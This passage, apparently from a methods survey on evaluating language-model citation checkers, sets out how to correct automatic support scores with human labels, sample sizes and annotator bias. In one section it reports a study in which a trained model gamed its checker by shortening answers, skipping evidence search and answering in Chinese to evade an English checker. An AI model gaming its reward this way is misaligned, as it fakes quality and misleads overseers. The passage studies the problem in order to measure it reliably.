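The researchers made their predictions before running the experiments but kept them in a private repository. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the thresholds they had set, and they report the failures.

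This experiment isn't circular, because the judge that gave feedback didn't score the results. It is relevant to citation training because a checker's incorrect feedback can make good answers worse, and a citation checker may also lack context, such as the other retrieved passages.

### Training one generator with several checkers

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) points out that citation benchmarks such as ALCE rely on a single entailment model rather than comparing judges. Aly and colleagues also used a single scorer when they compared training checkers. In a similar experiment, reported in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026), Ji, Kwak and colleagues trained a medical question-answering model with reinforcement learning, using four different checkers to reward claims that the retrieved evidence supported. A second reward compared the answers with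 reference answers.

One checker labelled at least 97% of claims as neutral, so its verdicts had almost no effect on training. GPT-4o-mini later found support for 80.1% of the claims made by the model trained with that checker. When GPT-4o-mini was also the training checker, the figure was 86.1%. Training on its verdicts therefore accounts for only about 6 points of the higher score, and some of those may be a real improvement. The two models' answers were about equally similar to physicians' answers.

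No held-out judge scored both models, so the experiment can't show how much of the 6 points is real. Each result also comes from a single training run. The paper gives two support rates for a third model, 54.0% and 80.1%, and is inconsistent about which checker produced them, so that model can't be included in the comparison.

Ji and colleagues also describe how the model learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini. Its answers shrank from an average of 394 characters to 130, because an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to contradict the evidence. A penalty for short answers partly corrected this, but the model then stopped searching for evidence in 98% of cases. A bonus for searching largely fixed that. In a later version with limits on searching, the model began answering in Chinese, which the English-language checker handled poorly. With all the corrections, the support rate reached 100%,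 but the answers were no closer to the physicians' than those of a model trained with a small local classifier.

Two recent studies of training with rubrics show how to isolate the checker's influence. Mahmoud and colleagues changed only the judge across their four main training runs. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the answers with the same prompts and criteria, and credited a criterion only if all three agreed. Any difference between the training score and the panel's score therefore came from the judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that changing the judge noticeably changed the trained model, even with the same rubric.

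The gains can also persist when a different judge scores the model. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) trained versions of a model to rewrite search queries, changing only the reward between them. A separate model, which was not trained in the experiment, then answered questions from the passages each version's queries found. Judges without access to the rubric compared these answers with reference answers, and their ranking of the versions matched the ranking by retrieval results. The version trained with the expert rubric also kept its advantage on three measures that didn't involve a judge.

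## Estimating the real gain from a small set of human labels

A developer can use a few hundred human labels to correct thousands of automatic scores. The labels show how far off the checker is on each system's answers, and the developer can adjust the measured gain accordingly.

### The difference estimator

Suppose a checker has scored every statement from a baseline and an improved system, and people have labelled a random sample from each. Let $v$ be the checker's verdict on a statement and $h$ the human label, both 1 or 0, and let $m_0$ and $m_1$ be the checker's scores for the two systems. The difference estimator of the real gain is

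$$\widehat{\Delta p} = (m_1 - m_0) + \overline{(h - v)}_1 - \overline{(h - v)}_0,$$

where the bars mean averages over the labelled statements from each system.

In the earlier best-of-four example, the measured gain was 30.1 points. Human labels would score the baseline at 70.0%, 1.0 point above the checker's 69.0%, and the selected answers at 90.7%, 8.4 points below the checker's 99.1%. The estimate is therefore 30.1 − 8.4 − 1.0 = 20.7 points, which is the true gain.

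The same arithmetic works on ALCE's reranking experiment, where TRUE scored the full benchmark and annotators judged only a sample. The figures are for citation recall, in points:

| Dataset | TRUE's gain, full benchmark | Annotators minus TRUE, ordinary answers | Annotators minus TRUE, reranked answers | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 11.2 | −0.6 | −4.6 | 7.2 |
| ELI5 | 18.2 | −2.0 | −3.3 | 16.9 |

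By this estimate, about 64% of the measured gain on ASQA and about 93% of the measured gain on ELI5 were real. Both figures are rough. TRUE and the annotators disagreed on about 15% of statements, so even 300 independent labels per system would leave a standard error of about 3 points on each corrected gain. The estimates also assume that the annotated answers were a random sample of the benchmark.

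### Prediction-powered inference

The difference estimator is an old tool from survey sampling. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended the idea into a general framework for combining a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions. For one system, with $n$ labelled and $N$ unlabelled statements, their 95% confidence interval is the corrected score plus or minus

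$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{h-v}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_v}{N}},$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is a variance. When $N$ is large, the width depends mostly on how much the checker's errors vary from one statement to the next. A constant error would cost nothing, because a few labels would reveal it.

The method requires a random sample of labelled statements and a checker that nobody has adjusted using those labels. The checker doesn't have to be accurate, and it can even be the one used in training, so a developer can keep a circular score and correct it.

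*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tested the approach on a comparison of two machine translation systems. Nominal 95% intervals based only on the automatic metric GEMBA contained the true difference between the systems about 30% of the time. Correcting them with human labels brought coverage close to 95% and gave narrower intervals than human labels alone.

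*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) applied prediction-powered inference to systems that answer questions from retrieved passages. It trains small judge models on synthetic questions and answers, then corrects their scores with human labels. One judge checks whether an answer is faithful to its passage, which is close to checking a citation. Using 200 labels from each of two datasets with human attribution labels, ARES estimated that 47.8% and 83.5% of answers were faithful, when the true figures were 45.8% and 85.9%. The judge used for the first estimate was right on only 62.5% of answers, so much of that estimate's accuracy must have come from the correction.

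ARES doesn't fully follow one of the rules, because Saad-Falcon and colleagues used the same human labels to decide when to stop training the judges and to correct the judges' scores. This can make a judge look more accurate than it is, though probably only slightly. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) advises using completely separate labels for the two purposes, and considers it cheating even to reword a judge's prompt after looking at where it disagrees with the labels.

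### Why each system needs its own labels

In the difference estimator, a correction shared by both systems cancels out and leaves the measured gain unchanged. Labelling only one system's answers and applying the result to both would therefore halve the work but fail to correct the gain.

Correcting only the improved system's score can give a worse estimate of the gain than correcting neither score. In Fierro and colleagues' study of planned answers, the entailment model scored the version without a plan about 26 points higher than the annotators did, and the version with copied questions about 16 points higher. The uncorrected scores show a rise of less than 2 points from the first version to the second. Correcting only the second score would turn that rise into a fall of about 14 points, while correcting both gives an estimated rise of about 11.

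Another way to reuse labels is to estimate the checker's error rates once and apply them to every system. Rearranging the earlier formula for the checker's score, $m = ap + b(1-p)$, gives true support as

$$p = \frac{m - b}{a - b}.$$

This correction dates from a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges. Unlike the difference estimator, it stays accurate when the share of correct answers differs between the labelled set and the test set. But it assumes that $a$ and $b$ are the same in the two sets, and selecting answers with the checker changes both values.

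In the best-of-four example, the baseline's error rates are $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$, and the selected answers score 0.991. The formula gives

$$\frac{0.991 - 0.2}{0.9 - 0.2} = 1.13,$$

or 113% support, which is impossible. A program that cuts values off at 1, as Lee and colleagues do for their confidence intervals, would hide the warning. Labels on the selected answers themselves show that the checker is 8.4 points too generous, and 0.991 − 0.084 recovers the true figure of 0.907.

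A milder shift produces no such warning. Suppose training raises true support from 70% to 80% but also raises the false-pass rate from 20% to 40%. The checker's score rises from 69% to 80%, a gain of 11 points, which is close to the true gain of 10. Correcting the new score with the old error rates gives 86% support and a gain of 16 points, which is a worse estimate than the uncorrected one.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more severe failure in real data. He compared two small models on biology questions, where the first was truly 4.8 points more accurate. These are the estimates of its lead with each of two judges:

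| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Error rates shared between models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Using shared error rates made the wrong answer more extreme, and the true value fell well outside the confidence intervals. Using separate labels for each model identified the correct leader but put its lead at about three times the true size. Fiedler attributes the remaining error to the judges, which could barely tell the first model's right answers from its wrong ones. No correction can make up for a judge that poor, so he recommends reporting $a - b$ for each system alongside the corrected result.

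Estimating new error rates on the selected answers would remove the bias in the best-of-four example, but the corrected estimate would have a large standard error. The correction divides by $a - b$, which is only about 0.07 after selection, so it magnifies every sampling error. By the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the standard error with 1,000 human labels would be 4 points, even with unlimited automatic scores. Averaging the same 1,000 labels would give a standard error of 0.9 points.

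### How many labels a comparison needs

Suppose true support rises from $p_0$ to $p_1$, and people label $n$ independent statements from each system. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}.$$

Reliably detecting a rise from 75% to 80% takes about 1,090 statements per system, or nearly 2,200 labels in total. A rise from 75% to 85% takes about 250 per system. Most of the human studies described earlier were too small to detect a five-point gain reliably.

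Measuring the size of a gain takes more human labels than detecting it. Suppose the checker reports a gain of 10 points and the real gain is 5, so the confirmed share (the real gain divided by the reported gain) is 50%. Estimating that share to within 20 percentage points requires estimating the real gain to within 2 points. At 95% confidence, that takes about 3,300 labeled statements per system.

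Some questions are hard for every system, usually because the search returned poor passages. Pairing, in which people judge both systems' answers to the same questions, cancels much of this variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the saving "free" because it needs no extra labels. With one statement per answer and a correlation of 0.5 between the two systems' results, pairing reduces the number of questions needed from 1,090 to about 550. In Gao, Sicilia and Shi's translation data, using different questions for each system increased the variance of the corrected estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

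**Several statements per answer.** Statements in one answer draw on the same passages, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If each answer supplies $k$ statements whose results have a correlation of $r$, the number of statements needed grows by a factor of about $1 + (k-1)r$. With five statements per answer and $r = 0.3$, the factor is 2.2, and 1,090 statements become about 2,400, from 480 answers. This may still take less annotator time than labeling one statement per answer, because an annotator reads the question and passages only once per answer. The analysis must account for the grouping. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

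Citation recall is usually averaged within each answer and then across answers, which complicates the correction because people label individual statements but the score is calculated per answer. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) deals with the same mismatch in search results, where people label documents but the score is calculated per query. For citations, the simplest solution is to label every statement in each sampled answer and treat the answer as one observation.

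### How much labelling a checker saves

Automatic scores can reduce these numbers, but only if the checker can still separate good statements from bad ones. A poor checker adds noise to the difference estimator, so Gao, Sicilia and Shi multiply all the checker's scores by a weight $\lambda$. A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the checker. Any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, and the best weight makes it at least as precise as human labels alone. With many unlabelled answers, the share of labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the checker's scores and people's scores.

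In the best-of-four example, the selecting checker would save about 48% of the labels needed to estimate support for the baseline, but only 5% for the selected answers. It passes nearly all of those, so its verdicts give almost no information about which are good. An independent held-out judge with the original error rates would save about 30%. Correcting a circular score is statistically sound, but using a held-out judge reduces the number of human labels needed. Arawjo suggests aiming for a saving of at least 40% and considers a judge that saves less than 20% not worth using. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) includes software for calculating label requirements in advance.

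Running two checkers can also reduce the number of labels needed. Statements on which the checkers disagree are more likely to include errors, so people can label a larger share of those. Suppose the checkers agree on 85% of statements and disagree on 15%, and the main checker wrongly passes 5% of the statements they agree on and 50% of those they disagree on. The best plan is to use about 29% of the labels on the disagreements, calculate the average error in each group, and weight the two averages by the groups' true sizes. This takes about a third fewer labels than simple random sampling for the same precision.

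Labelling only the statements on which the two checkers disagree would miss more than a third of the main checker's errors in this example, because those errors are in statements on which both checkers agree. A held-out judge can't reveal these shared errors. *Metric Match* (2026) also uses other judges' scores to choose texts for people to label, but it does so to estimate how closely a judge's scores follow human ones. A sample chosen for that purpose won't necessarily give an unbiased estimate of a gain.

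### Annotators who disagree

All these calculations assume that the human labels are correct. Lee and colleagues assume that annotators agree or that a fixed procedure settles their differences, and Gao, Sicilia and Shi leave annotator disagreement out of their model. But annotators also make errors, and these have the same effect as a checker's errors. If people judge 90% of supported and 90% of unsupported statements correctly, a real gain of 10 points is measured as 8, and the confirmed share is too low.

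With a fixed budget, labelling 1,000 statements once each gives a more precise average than labelling 500 twice. But a study needs some double labelling to measure how reliable its annotators are. A reasonable compromise is to have two people independently label a random subset of statements from both systems and a third person settle their disagreements. The rules for partial support and uncited sentences should be written before labelling starts. Otherwise, if the annotators and the checker follow different rules, the difference would look like checker error.

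Differences in how strict annotators are distort the comparison more if the annotators label different systems. Having the same person label both systems' answers to a question removes most of this effect. Arawjo also recommends choosing the questions at random, labelling the same ones for every system, and reporting how well the annotators agreed. His minimum of 30 labels per system is meant to keep the correction stable, but it is far too few to detect a gain of five points.

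Annotators shouldn't know which system wrote an answer or what the checker decided. Someone who expects the trained model to be better may accept its doubtful citations, and someone who sees a "supported" verdict may read the passage less carefully. Either bias would raise the confirmed share without any real improvement. The risk is greatest when a paper's own authors do the labelling, as some of CaLF's did.

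Hiding the system's name may not stop annotators from recognizing it, because training often changes the style of answers visibly, for example by shortening sentences or reducing the number of citations per statement. Researchers can randomize the order of the answers and format the citations uniformly, but they can't remove differences in wording without changing what they want to measure. They can ask annotators afterwards to guess which system wrote each answer. If the guesses are clearly better than chance, the labels may still be sound, but a small gain would need confirmation from annotators who have no stake in the result.
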